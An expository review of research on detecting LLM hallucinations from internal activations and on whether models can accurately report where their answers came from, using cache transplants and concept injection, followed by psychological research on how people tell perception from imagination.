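*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) proposes a reason why some errors are hard to detect from activations. Texts often mention Barack Obama together with Chicago, where he lived for many years. A model may use this association to answer that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. Cheang and colleagues call this an *associated hallucination*. If a model has no information about a Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the answer has little to do with her name, so it is an *unassociated hallucination*.

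The researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For every wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was greater than the average for correct answers, they labelled the error an associated hallucination, and otherwise an unassociated one. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's numbers were similar.

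Inside the models, associated errors closely resembled correct answers. The activations for the name were about as strong, and attention carried about as much information from the name to the final position. The similarity in attention partly results from the labelling, which used attention. However, corrupting the activations at the name or at the final position also had similar effects on correct answers and associated errors, and much weaker effects on unassociated errors.

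The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of error from correct answers. The two probes use the activations at the final position and the attention to the name. The last row compares five sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on final activations | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
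| Probe on attention | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge about the subject, not whether its answer is true. Their labelling may exaggerate the contrast, because blocking the name probably changes the output more when the model was confident to begin with. The associated group may therefore contain mostly confident errors, which would explain why the answer's probability does not help detect them. The best probe still stayed above chance, and Tan and colleagues' probes, tested on different questions, did better on self-consistent errors. Activations therefore seem to contain some information about truth, but much less than tests dominated by unassociated errors would suggest.

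Associated errors were most common for well-known people, making up 14% of the answers about the people with the most Wikipedia page views and 1% of those about the people with the fewest. These errors matter in practice because users probably ask about well-known people more often.

Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline to answer. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new prompts that had led to such errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, which is close to the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for prompts that had led to them to only 33%.

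### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A probe may learn features of its training set that merely correlate with errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a clear case of this in RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model responses in which people marked content that the source material didn't support. The responses answer questions, summarise texts or turn data records into prose. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the responses based on data records contained marked hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries.

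Dubanowska and colleagues compared existing detectors with a rule that flags all responses that were based on data records and no others. The rule had an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as SAPLMA (0.70) and ReDeEP (0.73 to 0.75), the method from the previous section that combines attention with a measure of recall. Within individual tasks, the ReDeEP version with 0.73 overall scored only 0.40 to 0.64, so its overall score came largely from differences between the tasks.

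They then trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD. A linear probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51, and ReDeEP and SAPLMA scored 0.52 and 0.55. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that negating the test sentences reduced SAPLMA's accuracy to chance.

Results on medical questions are more mixed. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three of them specialised in medicine. The probes' AUROC on four datasets combined ranged from 0.77 to 0.86. A probe trained for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of exam questions scored 0.86 on other questions from that set and 0.76 on a different medical exam, but only 0.63 on expert-labelled questions about research papers. A probe trained on those research questions scored 0.54 and 0.56 on the exams.

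The combined scores may have the same weakness as those on RAGTruth. Another model, Meditron-7B, was wrong on more than 70% of the exam questions but on only 5% of one of the research sets, so recognising the dataset would help a probe predict errors. Meditron's combined score was 0.80, but separate probes for the two exams, which made up nearly three quarters of the examples, scored only 0.61 and 0.58.

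Vankadaru and colleagues also tested whether the neurons that predicted errors caused those errors. They changed the activations of the most predictive neurons while the model answered, then did the same with random neurons. The output changed by an average of 0.012 for the predictive neurons and 0.008 for the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Stronger interventions didn't make the answers more accurate, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 errors, but the larger ones gave the same result.

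The reason may be that the information is spread across many neurons. A probe on 500 random neurons from the best layer did almost as well as the best probe, so no small group of neurons seems to be responsible. Changing whole circuits or several layers might still work.

### Checking an answer against a document

Some of the best recent results come from a narrower task. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate language model, the observer, process a document, a question and a finished response without generating any text. They averaged the observer's middle-layer activations over the response and trained a linear probe to predict whether the response contained anything the document didn't support. "Grounding" in the title means that the document supports the response, whether or not the response would change with the document.

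On RAGTruth, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 with four different observers. The scores within each task are more informative because the tasks in this dataset differ so much. The best observer, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 0.88 on data records, 0.86 on questions and 0.84 on summaries, so task differences can't explain most of its success. Asking the observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave much lower scores, 0.42 to 0.73, though with only one untuned prompt. Combining the best probe with LettuceDetect, a program that marks unsupported stretches of text, raised the overall score to 0.92.

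The probe doesn't need access to the model that wrote the response, so it also works on commercial systems. With the same observer, it scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on responses from each of six models. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02. On a different benchmark, HaluEval, the probe scored 0.84 to 0.94 for questions but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries and 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue. It transferred much better than the other probes Dubanowska and colleagues tested, though unevenly.

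The six models all date from 2023. Unsupported content was much rarer in responses from the two OpenAI models, at about 10%, and the probe's default threshold worked poorly on those responses. Its F1, a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, was 0.40 on them, compared with 0.76 overall.

### What each detector can answer

Semantic entropy can't show whether an answer came from the input or from the model's memory, because either source can produce stable or varying answers. Suppose a document gives a refund period of 30 days on one page and 90 days on another. A model that reads it faithfully might give each answer five times out of ten. The entropy would then be log 2, or 0.69 nats, even though every answer came from the document. The entropy is zero if the model answers "Sydney" ten times from memory, and also if it copies "London" ten times from the false prompt about Poland's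 capital.

In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues left out the passages that came with some of the question sets, because the models would have made too few mistakes with them. The facts in all the answers therefore came from the models' weights, and semantic entropy distinguished between answers from the same source. According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), high semantic entropy can't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to pass it on internally.

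The labels used to train a truthfulness probe mark whether an answer is correct, regardless of whether it came from the input or the model's weights. If most of the errors in the training data came from the weights, the probe might learn to detect recall, and would then miss errors that the model copied from a false document.

The score from Rathmayr and colleagues' probe depends only on the text of the document, the question and the response. If the document gives Warsaw as the capital of Poland, the answer "Warsaw" gets the same score whether the model took it from the document or would have given it without the document. In Abbas and colleagues' tests with edited passages, whether a passage supported an answer predicted the answer's source no better than chance.

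The Air Canada chatbot illustrates what each type of detector can find. If the chatbot had no policy in its context and made up a different rule each time it was asked, semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT could detect its uncertainty. If it made up the same rule every time, both methods would miss the error, but a check against the airline's documents could show that the rule was unsupported. That check would not show whether the chatbot lacked the correct policy or had it in context and ignored it.

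If the chatbot had accurately repeated an outdated policy, its answer would be stable and supported but still false. A truthfulness probe is meant to detect false answers, but it would probably miss this one, because the new policy might be in neither the weights nor the context. Somebody would have to compare the answer with the airline's current rules to catch the error.

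## Asking a model where its answer came from

Asking a model where its answer came from is simpler than building a detector. Air Canada's customer could have asked the chatbot whether its rule came from the airline's policy or from general knowledge. The reply would have been a *source report*, a model's own statement of where its answer came from. A source report is itself an output, and it may depend on how the model produced the answer or may be a plausible guess from the visible text. Such guesses are often right. For example, anyone who reads "The capital of France is Tokyo" in a document and then sees the answer "Tokyo" can tell, without examining the network, that the answer came from the document.

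Researchers have asked models whether an answer came from a document or from memory, whether the user or the model supplied a word, and whether an object was in a picture or only in the network's activations. The transcript of a conversation shows who supplied a word, but not whether an answer such as "Paris" came from the document or the weights when both contain it. If an experimenter adds a concept directly to the activations, the transcript shows no sign of it until the model mentions it.

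### Document or memory

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, gave four open language models with 7 to 32 billion weights simple factual questions, each with a one-sentence document. The instructions told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted their knowledge. After each answer, the experimenters asked whether it came from the document ("context") or from the model's own knowledge ("knowledge"). These are the expected results for the capital of France:

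| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

The experiment included only runs in which both the answer and the source report were as expected. These made up at least 92% of runs in all but one condition. This selection gave every later test a known starting point, but it also means the experiment can't show how often source reports are accurate.

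A model could arrive at "context" by rereading the document when it gets the source question, by comparing its answer with what it knows, or by using information left over from answering. To find out which, Afendulev and colleagues edited the *key-value cache*. At every layer, a transformer computes a key k and a value v for each token. The key determines how much attention later tokens pay to this one, and the value is the information they receive. When an attention head processes a new token, it computes a query q and outputs

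Σₜ aₜvₜ, where aₜ = exp(q · kₜ / √d) / Σₛ exp(q · kₛ / √d)

and d is the length of a key. Later tokens can't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the program computes them once and stores them in the cache. They contain more than the identity of the token. The "Paris" in an answer has different keys and values after a document about France than after one about snow.

In the first test, a model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The experimenters then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one, kept the cached question and answer, and asked where the answer came from. All four models still said "context" in 100% of cases, although they could quote the replacement document correctly. When a model had answered from memory, adding a document with the right answer afterwards never changed its report from "knowledge"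 to "context" either, so the models weren't rereading the document to identify the source.

In the second test, they paired two runs that had the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the cached question and answer from one run into the other. The visible text, including the document, stayed the same, but every report changed to match the run the cache came from, in all four models and in both directions. Copying between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing. When Afendulev and colleagues repeated both tests with Wikipedia paragraphs, 97.2% to 100% of the reports followed the copied cache, and editing the document had almost no effect.

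The answer "Paris" is the same in both runs, so comparing it with the model's knowledge can't explain why the report changes. In another case, Qwen3-8B had answered with the false capital given in its document. Copying in only the question's cache from a run with a neutral document made it report "knowledge" every time, even though in 97% of cases it could still read the false capital in the document. The same operation worked on only 26% of the larger Qwen3-32B's reports, so how the information is divided between the question and the answer varies by model.

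Processing the same text again after a different document produces a different cache, so the cache may not record how the model originally wrote the answer. Suppose a chatbot answers "Paris" from memory, and its operator then adds a document about the capital of France at the start of the conversation and has the model reprocess everything. The text is now identical to that of a run that had the document from the beginning, so the model will report "context" for an answer it wrote before the document was added.

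### Steering the report

Afendulev and colleagues also looked for a direction in the cache that determines the report, much as Minder and colleagues looked for one that determines the answer. At each layer, they averaged the values over the question or answer and took the mean difference between runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

d = mean(V_supporting − V_irrelevant)

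They then added αd to the values of a finished run or subtracted it from them. They had computed d from some kinds of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and tested it on others, such as authors and painters. With α = 3, adding or subtracting αd changed between 98.9% and 100% of the reports in the two smaller models. Random directions of the same size changed at most 1.1% of them.

To check that the transplant works through the same information, they copied the whole cached question and answer but restored the component along the fitted directions to its original value. For the values, they used Minder and colleagues' method for swapping a component between two runs, and they used a similar method for the keys. This small correction reduced the share of reports changed by the transplant from 100% to 1.1% in one model and 0% in the other. Copying only these components changed 97.9%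 and 100% of the reports, respectively. Restoring other components that accounted for a similar share of the difference between the runs preserved at least 94.7% of the effect.

Adding or subtracting d while the model was still answering changed the answer itself. When the two models had a document giving a false capital and an instruction to use that document, the change made them switch to the remembered answer in 71% and 51% of cases. When the instruction was to distrust the document, the opposite change made them switch to the document's answer in 85% and 73% of cases. Random directions caused far fewer switches, although one model followed the document in 24% of cases after a random change to its internal values. The information behind the report is therefore at least related to the choice of source.

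But d comes from comparing runs in which the document supports the answer with runs in which it doesn't. It could represent that the evidence was available, that the model used it, or both, and Afendulev and colleagues state that their experiments don't separate these. For example, when the document correctly gives Paris as the capital, the expected report is "context", but the model would also have answered "Paris" without the document. If the model recalled the answer and only registered that the document agreed, "context" would be a false report, but the experiment would count it as the expected one.

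For a more direct test, they kept the false document and changed the instruction, so that the same model answered "Tokyo" in one run and "Paris" in the other. For 48% of the facts in one model and 78% in the other, the answer changed as intended and the model's report of its source changed with it. The report therefore doesn't depend only on whether a relevant document is present. It could still depend on whether the document agrees with the answer, because that changed too.

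### User or model

Determining who supplied a word should be easier, since the conversation contains the answer. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a task that psychologists use to test whether people can distinguish what they perceived from what they imagined. On half the trials the model received two words and had to repeat the second, and on the other half it received one word and had to make up a partner. It then labelled the second word "external" if the prompt had supplied it and "internal" if the model had made it up. They tested six models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

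When the question came immediately, every model identified all of its own words correctly, but the task was easier because the blank it had filled was still in the conversation just above the question. Accuracy on supplied words ranged from 48% to 100%. Much of this variation arose because models sometimes wrote a different word from the one they were supposed to repeat. Gemma 3 12B did so on 63% of these trials when it had to do the whole task in one reply. If it then labelled the word "internal", the experimenters counted this as an error, even though the model had come up with the word itself.

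In the second experiment, each model completed 10 or 20 pairs and then judged them, with only the first word of each pair as a reminder. Across 4,800 conversations, accuracy was 48% for the models' own words and 66% for supplied ones. In half of the conversations, the models received feedback after each response. Accuracy without feedback was 38% for their own words and 76% for supplied ones, while accuracy with feedback was about 57% for both.

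The gap in the conversations without feedback looks as if models remember supplied words better, but a bias towards "external" could produce it too. A model that gave that label to three quarters of all words at random would score 25% on its own words and 75% on supplied ones. A standard measure that separates discrimination from bias is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of its own words that the model labels "internal", F is the share of supplied words that it labels "internal", and z converts a share into the corresponding position on a bell curve. For the random model, H and F are both 0.25, so d′ is zero. Without feedback, most of the six models had a d′ close to zero. One version of Gemma 3 27B labelled every one of its own words "external" in 376 of 400 conversations. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, with a d′ of 2.0 for the shorter lists and 1.6 for the longer ones.

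Feedback lowered Gemma 3 12B's d′ to −0.95 on the shorter lists, meaning that the model tended to swap the two labels. Feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's d′ to 2.3 but made its confidence ratings misleading, because a randomly chosen correct judgement had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only 34% of the time. Across all models, confidence in the delayed test depended mostly on which model was answering and hardly at all on whether the judgement was right.

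The models failed even though the earlier pairs were part of the same conversation. A program could have found the answer by searching the transcript for the first word and checking whether a blank followed it. However, Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum context length at the software's default, so the models may not have received the earliest pairs in conversations that exceeded it. The wording of the test could also have confused the models. Whatever the cause, a chatbot that attributes its own earlier words to the user may go on to treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

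### Concept injection

A model can give the correct label in the word-pair task just by reading the text. To test whether a report depends on the network's internal state, an experimenter has to know that state independently of the text. *Concept injection* makes this possible by adding the activation pattern of a chosen concept to a running network. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) introduced the method in experiments on Anthropic's Claude models.

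To obtain the pattern for a word such as "bread", the program records the activations h for the request "Tell me about bread" just before the model replies, and subtracts the average over the same request with other words:

v_bread = h_bread − mean(h_other)

The experimenter then tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. While the model processes the question and answers it, the program adds a multiple of v_bread to the activations at one layer. The prompt is the same in trials with and without an injection, so nothing in it indicates which kind of trial it is.

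Lindsey requires a model's report on its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state, so that the report would have been different if the state had been different. This is the same counterfactual condition as for the yellow banana, with an activation pattern in place of the photograph. The dependence also can't run through the model's own words. If a model keeps mentioning bread, it can conclude from its own text that something is making it do so, just as a reader could. Finally, the model has to represent the state as one of its own states. If an injection makes "love" the most likely next word, a model that has begun "I am thinking about" will finish with "love" without having registered anything unusual beforehand. Lindsey had no direct test for this last condition, but asked the model whether there was an injected thought before asking what it was, so that a higher probability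 of saying the word wouldn't be enough for a correct answer.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named about 20% of 50 injected concepts at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other seven Claude models did worse. Versions trained only to predict text reported injections about as often with an injection as without one.

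The way the model failed depended on the strength of the injection. Weak injections usually had no effect on the report. Strong ones took over the output, so that injecting "dust" led the model to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. At strengths in between, the model sometimes denied having an injected thought but mentioned the concept anyway. With "ocean" injected, for instance, it added to its denial that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey left out the explanation about injected thoughts and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only two of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept.

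In a further experiment, the model reads a sentence and has to reply with the first word that comes to mind, but the experimenter fills in the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it meant to say "bread", the model usually says it was an accident. If the experimenter also injects the "bread" pattern while the model reads the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often says it meant the word, and may invent a reason for choosing it. Injecting the pattern of a different word has much less effect, as does injecting the "bread" pattern after the reply.

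The model therefore judges its replies by activations from before the reply as well as by whether they suit the visible text, which fits the result of the cache transplants. But the experimenter chose the word in every trial, so when the injection makes the model claim the word, its report is wrong. A report that depends on an internal state is informative about that state, but it will mislead about the output's source whenever the state doesn't match that source.

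### Seen or thought

Vision-language models can get an object from a picture or from an injected pattern. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) tested whether these models can distinguish the two. The model had to name the main object in the image, state whether there was an injected thought, and name that thought. They added the pattern at the tokens where the model's reply begins and at every word it wrote, with a size relative to the existing activations:

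h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here v̂ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the token's activation vector. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the activation vector.

Gemma-3-27B did best. With a plain grey image and an injection strength of α = 0.2 at layer 37 of 62, it reported an injected thought in 45% of 150 trials. In 35% of the trials, it also named the right concept and didn't list it as something in the image. It gave three false alarms in 972 trials without an injection (0.3%). The experimenters had chosen the layer and strength using 50 of the concepts, and on the other 100 the success rate was 33%.

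The model was much less reliable at reporting whether the concept was thought or seen. It never listed the injected object as part of the grey image at half the standard strength, but it did so in 23% of trials at the standard strength and 51% at double the strength. A stronger signal made a thought easier to detect, but it also made the model more likely to report an object that wasn't in the image.

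Correct reports nearly disappeared when the image showed one object and the injected pattern represented another. The success rate fell from 35% to 3%, and from 42% to 2% on a set of real photographs. To locate the effect, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the real image's activations with those of the grey image from a certain layer onwards. Starting at layer 15 restored the success rate to 33%, but starting at layer 25 left it below 3%. The object's influence must therefore have reached the rest of the network between those layers.

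The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. The standard prompt stated that an injected thought is separate from the image. Without this sentence, success fell to 10%, and the model listed the injected concept as visible in 65% of trials. Asking about the injection before the image reduced success to zero. With a paraphrased prompt, Gemma made the opposite error and reported injected thoughts for 93% of ordinary pictures when there was no injection. It named associations with the visible object, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog.

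The model sometimes failed to report a concept that was available to it. For the prompt that asked about the injection first, the experimenters found a direction at layer 45 that made the model more likely to report an injection. Adding this direction raised success from zero to 39% on concepts they hadn't used to find it. With a prompt closer to Lindsey's, adding the same direction made the model claim an injection more often, but it hardly ever named the concept correctly, and the concept kept appearing in its description of the image.

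The location of the injection also affected the report. When the researchers took patterns from pictures instead of words and added them at the image tokens in layer 21, Gemma described the object as visible in 47% of trials and never reported an injection. Random patterns added at the same tokens, at higher strength, led it to report an injection in up to 46% of trials. Gemma could therefore react to a meaningless disturbance at those tokens, yet it treated the patterns from pictures as part of the image. This resembles the "spurious image" that Ben-Levi and colleagues propose as one kind of mirage. The experiment shows that picture-like activations would be enough to produce a confident visual report, but not that they arise without an experimenter adding them.

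The same intervention also changed ordinary captions, even though the prompt didn't mention thoughts. Across 108 photographs, adding the pattern of an absent object at the image tokens raised the share of captions mentioning that object from 0% to 87%. The effect was much smaller when the model was asked directly whether the object was in the photograph. "Yes" answers rose from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and unrelated or random patterns had similar effects.

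### The other models and the controls

Five other vision-language models did the same task. The table shows the percentage of trials with each result, using a grey image and each model's best settings. A name counts as correct only if the model wrote the exact word, reported an injection and didn't list the object as visible. For the "Named without the question" column, the prompt didn't mention injections and asked for the first word that came to mind.

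| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | Named without the question | Listed it as visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 5.3 | – | 48.7 |

LLaVA didn't follow the format of the comparison prompt, so it has no result for it. InternVL's reports are uninformative because it also claimed an injection for 150 of 151 images without one, although not for the grey image.

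The comparison prompt addresses the objection that naming a concept is just ordinary steering. If a pattern pushes the output towards "dog", the model may write "dog" whenever it needs a word. Steering easily explains the correct names in four of the five other models, which named the concept more often without the question than with it. In Gemma, the question raised the rate from 3% to 31%. This large difference comes from one comparison prompt, in a model whose success rate can drop from 35% to zero when the order of the questions changes. Several comparison prompts would make the case stronger. Lindsey tested a related possibility, that Claude claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept. When the prompt invited Claude to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

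Another objection is that an injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Both studies tested this by injecting concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", and "yes" answers didn't become more frequent. This rules out a general tendency to answer "yes", but not one limited to questions about unusual internal states. Such a tendency can't explain how a model names the injected concept correctly, so the objection is weaker for Gemma and Claude than for a model like Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported 61% of the injections and named 3%.

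The hardest explanation to exclude is that the model infers the injection from the text. Lindsey guarded against the obvious version by counting only replies in which the model reported an injection before it mentioned the concept. A subtler possibility is that the model infers the injection from the prompt. If an injected pattern makes the network predict text about bread, a question about neural networks will be improbable by comparison, and the model could use this mismatch to detect that something is wrong. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injections in open models and investigated this mechanism, which they call probability matching. It would allow a model to report an injection without any access to the concept, and steering could then make the model name it.

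Random patterns are some evidence against this in Gemma. At the standard strength and position, they never led the model to report an injection, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough by itself. Lindsey found that random patterns had to be considerably larger than concept patterns before Claude reported any, and even then it reported only nine in 100. But a random pattern may not make the network expect any particular text, in which case it would cause no mismatch. The controls therefore don't show whether these models recognise the injected concept directly or infer it from a mismatch and a push towards a word.

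Lindsey's effect with pre-filled answers hasn't appeared with pictures. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues pre-filled the wrong name for an object, Gemma rejected it in 99% of trials, and injecting the wrong object's pattern beforehand raised acceptance to at most 1.3%. Gemma may have rejected the names because it could compare them with the picture, whereas in Lindsey's version any word could have been the model's answer.

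### Conditions for trusting a source report

A model's report of its source is trustworthy only if it is accurate in cases where the source is known without asking the model. For documents, these cases have to include some where the model was given the evidence but didn't use it, because that is when a report of what was available would differ from a report of what was used. Abbas and colleagues' edited passages could provide some, since the models occasionally kept the original value. Passages that agree with the model's weights would be an even better test if anyone knew which report was correct, but either source could have produced the answer.

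The report should also change when the source changes and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. The cache transplants meet part of the first condition. Gemma clearly fails the second, since the strength of a pattern, the order of two questions or a zebra in the picture can make the model report a thought as something it saw, or make that report disappear. A user who gets the report "I saw it in the image" would have to know how the model responds to that exact wording before concluding anything from it.

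It helps to compare a model's report of where its answer came from with a guess by another model that has only the transcript. If the guess is as accurate as the report, asking the first model adds nothing. Lindsey describes a disagreement about a similar comparison. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour were more accurate than other models trained to predict that same behaviour, which suggests that models use information about themselves that others lack. Song and colleagues attributed such advantages to similarity, because a model better predicts models that are similar to it, and it is most similar to itself.

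Training can improve reports considerably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises results from Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect injected patterns. On concepts that weren't in the training data, the models detected up to 95.5% of the patterns and named 71.2%, with no false alarms. But training rewards the correct label however the model arrives at it, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite work suggesting that trained reports may rely on correlated signals. A model trained on artificial injections could become very good at detecting them without getting better at reporting where an ordinary answer came from. None of these experiments measured accuracy on ordinary questions with ordinary documents, which is what matters for a chatbot.

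For the Air Canada chatbot, a report of "knowledge" would have been a good reason to look up the policy. A report of "context" would have been weaker reassurance, because the model might give it whenever a document seems to agree with its answer. The operator could check by changing "90 days" to "60 days" in a copy of the document and asking the customer's question again in a new conversation.

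## How people tell perception from imagination

People also confuse what they see with what they imagine. In 1910, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked people to look at a point on a screen and picture an object there, such as a tomato, a leaf or a banana. As they did, she secretly projected a faint patch of colour with the right size and shape onto the screen from behind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, none of them realised they were seeing something real, except a couple of times when somebody mishandled the projector. Psychologists named this the *Perky effect*.

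The projections still influenced what people reported. Some were surprised to find their banana upright when they had been trying to imagine it lying flat, and one person who was trying to imagine a maple leaf reported an elm leaf instead. Other details, such as the veins of a leaf or a readable title on a book, had no basis in the projection. Perky's subjects thought they had imagined both the input-driven details, such as the banana's orientation, and the internally generated ones, such as the leaf's veins.

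The effect has been hard to reproduce. In Segal's first attempts to repeat the experiment decades later, subjects saw the patches clearly, as had witnesses who weren't trying to imagine anything. She succeeded only after getting people to relax. In one experiment, people imagined the New York skyline while she projected a faint tomato, and several reported New York at sunset. Segal concluded that imagining something interferes with vision and makes faint objects harder to detect, not that images and faint percepts are inherently indistinguishable. Recent papers mostly use "Perky effect" for this loss of sensitivity. But the loss can't fully explain the sunset or the upright banana, because in those cases the projection still affected what people experienced.

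### Memories without labels

Perky's subjects judged an experience while they were having it, but people also have to decide whether something they remember really happened. Psychologists call this *reality monitoring* too. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an explanation that later became part of the *source-monitoring framework*. According to the summary in *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023), memories carry no label that gives their source, so people infer it from what the memory contains. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental effort that produced them.

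If people use effort as a cue, they should mistake their own ideas for someone else's when the ideas came easily. *Perceptual reality monitoring* (Dijkstra, Kok and Fleming, 2022) describes a 1981 experiment by Johnson, Raye and others that found this. People later had to say whether they had thought of a word themselves or the experimenter had presented it. They more often attributed their own words to the experimenter when they had received the first letter as a hint. Sensory detail can also mislead people, since those who imagine something more vividly are more likely to remember it as real.

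### Intention and signal strength

Effort and detail could also help people judge whether an experience is perceived or imagined while it is happening. Psychologists have proposed two main accounts of this judgment, one based on intention and the other on the strength of the signal.

The intention account comes from research on movement. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy of the command, known as the *corollary discharge*, to circuits that predict what the movement will do to the senses. These circuits form a *forward model*. The brain then discounts whatever the forward model predicted:

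unexplained signal = received signal − predicted signal

If a person's eyes turn 10 degrees to the right, the image on the retina shifts 10 degrees, but the brain predicts this shift from its command to move the eyes and cancels it, so the room seems to stay still. If the room turned 10 degrees while the eyes stayed still, there would be no command and no prediction, so the brain would treat the whole shift as an external event.

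In imagination, the intention to picture a banana would take the place of the command. The brain would discount banana-like signals as its own, which would explain why Perky's subjects attributed a real banana-shaped patch to their imagination. The account could also explain why some people with schizophrenia hear voices, since inner speech that the forward model fails to predict may seem to come from someone else. But *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (Dijkstra and Fleming, 2023) points out that images often come to mind without any intention, and people seldom mistake them for real objects.

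On the signal-strength account, the brain treats an experience as real if its signal exceeds a threshold. This could work because imagery is usually weaker and less detailed than perception. In a 2022 review, Dijkstra and colleagues attribute this difference to anatomy. Signals from the eyes enter the visual cortex through connections that strongly drive its neurons. Imagery starts in higher visual areas and travels back through connections that mostly adjust activity already under way. Neurons in those higher areas also respond to larger parts of the visual field, so the signals they send back are less precise.

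Strength can't be the only cue, however, because some people have extremely vivid imagery and still know they are imagining, and people can recognise a faint object as real. *Imagery* (2026) traces the strength account to the philosopher David Hume, who held that vivid appearances seem real and fainter ones imaginary. The paper defines "strength" as a combination of vividness, plausibility, controllability and other properties. This deals with the counterexamples but makes the two accounts harder to separate, because controllability is close to what the intention account relies on.

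### One trial per person

Once people know that a real picture may appear, they start looking for it. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore gave each person only one trial with a real picture. In their first experiment, 272 online participants imagined a *grating*, a pattern of tilted stripes, on a screen of flickering noise and rated the vividness of their imagery from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, a faint grating gradually appeared in the noise, either with the same tilt as the imagined one or perpendicular to it. Participants rated their imagery again, then said whether there had really been a grating on the screen.

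To derive predictions, Dijkstra and Fleming wrote each account as a formula. Let X be the strength of the signal from the screen and V the strength of the imagery. A person answers "real" if the perceived strength P exceeds a threshold T. Leaving out a scaling factor, the models for a grating with the imagined tilt are:

| Model | Perceived strength P | Reported vividness | Effect of imagining the same tilt |
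|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | X | V | No change in "real" answers |
| Intention discounts the signal | X − V | V | Fewer "real" answers |
| Mixed signals | X + V | X + V | More "real" answers |

Suppose X is 1, V is 2 and T is 2.5. Then P is 1 with separate signals, −1 with discounting and 3 with mixing, so only the mixed signal exceeds the threshold. If the real grating has the other tilt, the imagery doesn't affect P, which is 1 in all three models. The actual models also include random variation, so some people answer "real" in every case.

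In the experiment, 41% of people answered "real" when the grating had the tilt they were imagining, compared with 25% when it had the other tilt. Within the same-tilt group, those who answered "real" rated their imagery on that trial 3.1 on average, compared with 2.2 for those who answered "imagined". Both differences are in the direction that mixing predicts, which is the opposite of what discounting predicts.

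People might have rated the grating by mistake instead of their imagery. To check this, Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment without any grating. They continued until 40 people had reported one, which took 339 participants after exclusions. Those 40 rated the vividness of their imagery at 2.8 on average, and the others rated theirs at 2.3. "Real" answers therefore still went with more vivid imagery when there was no grating to rate.

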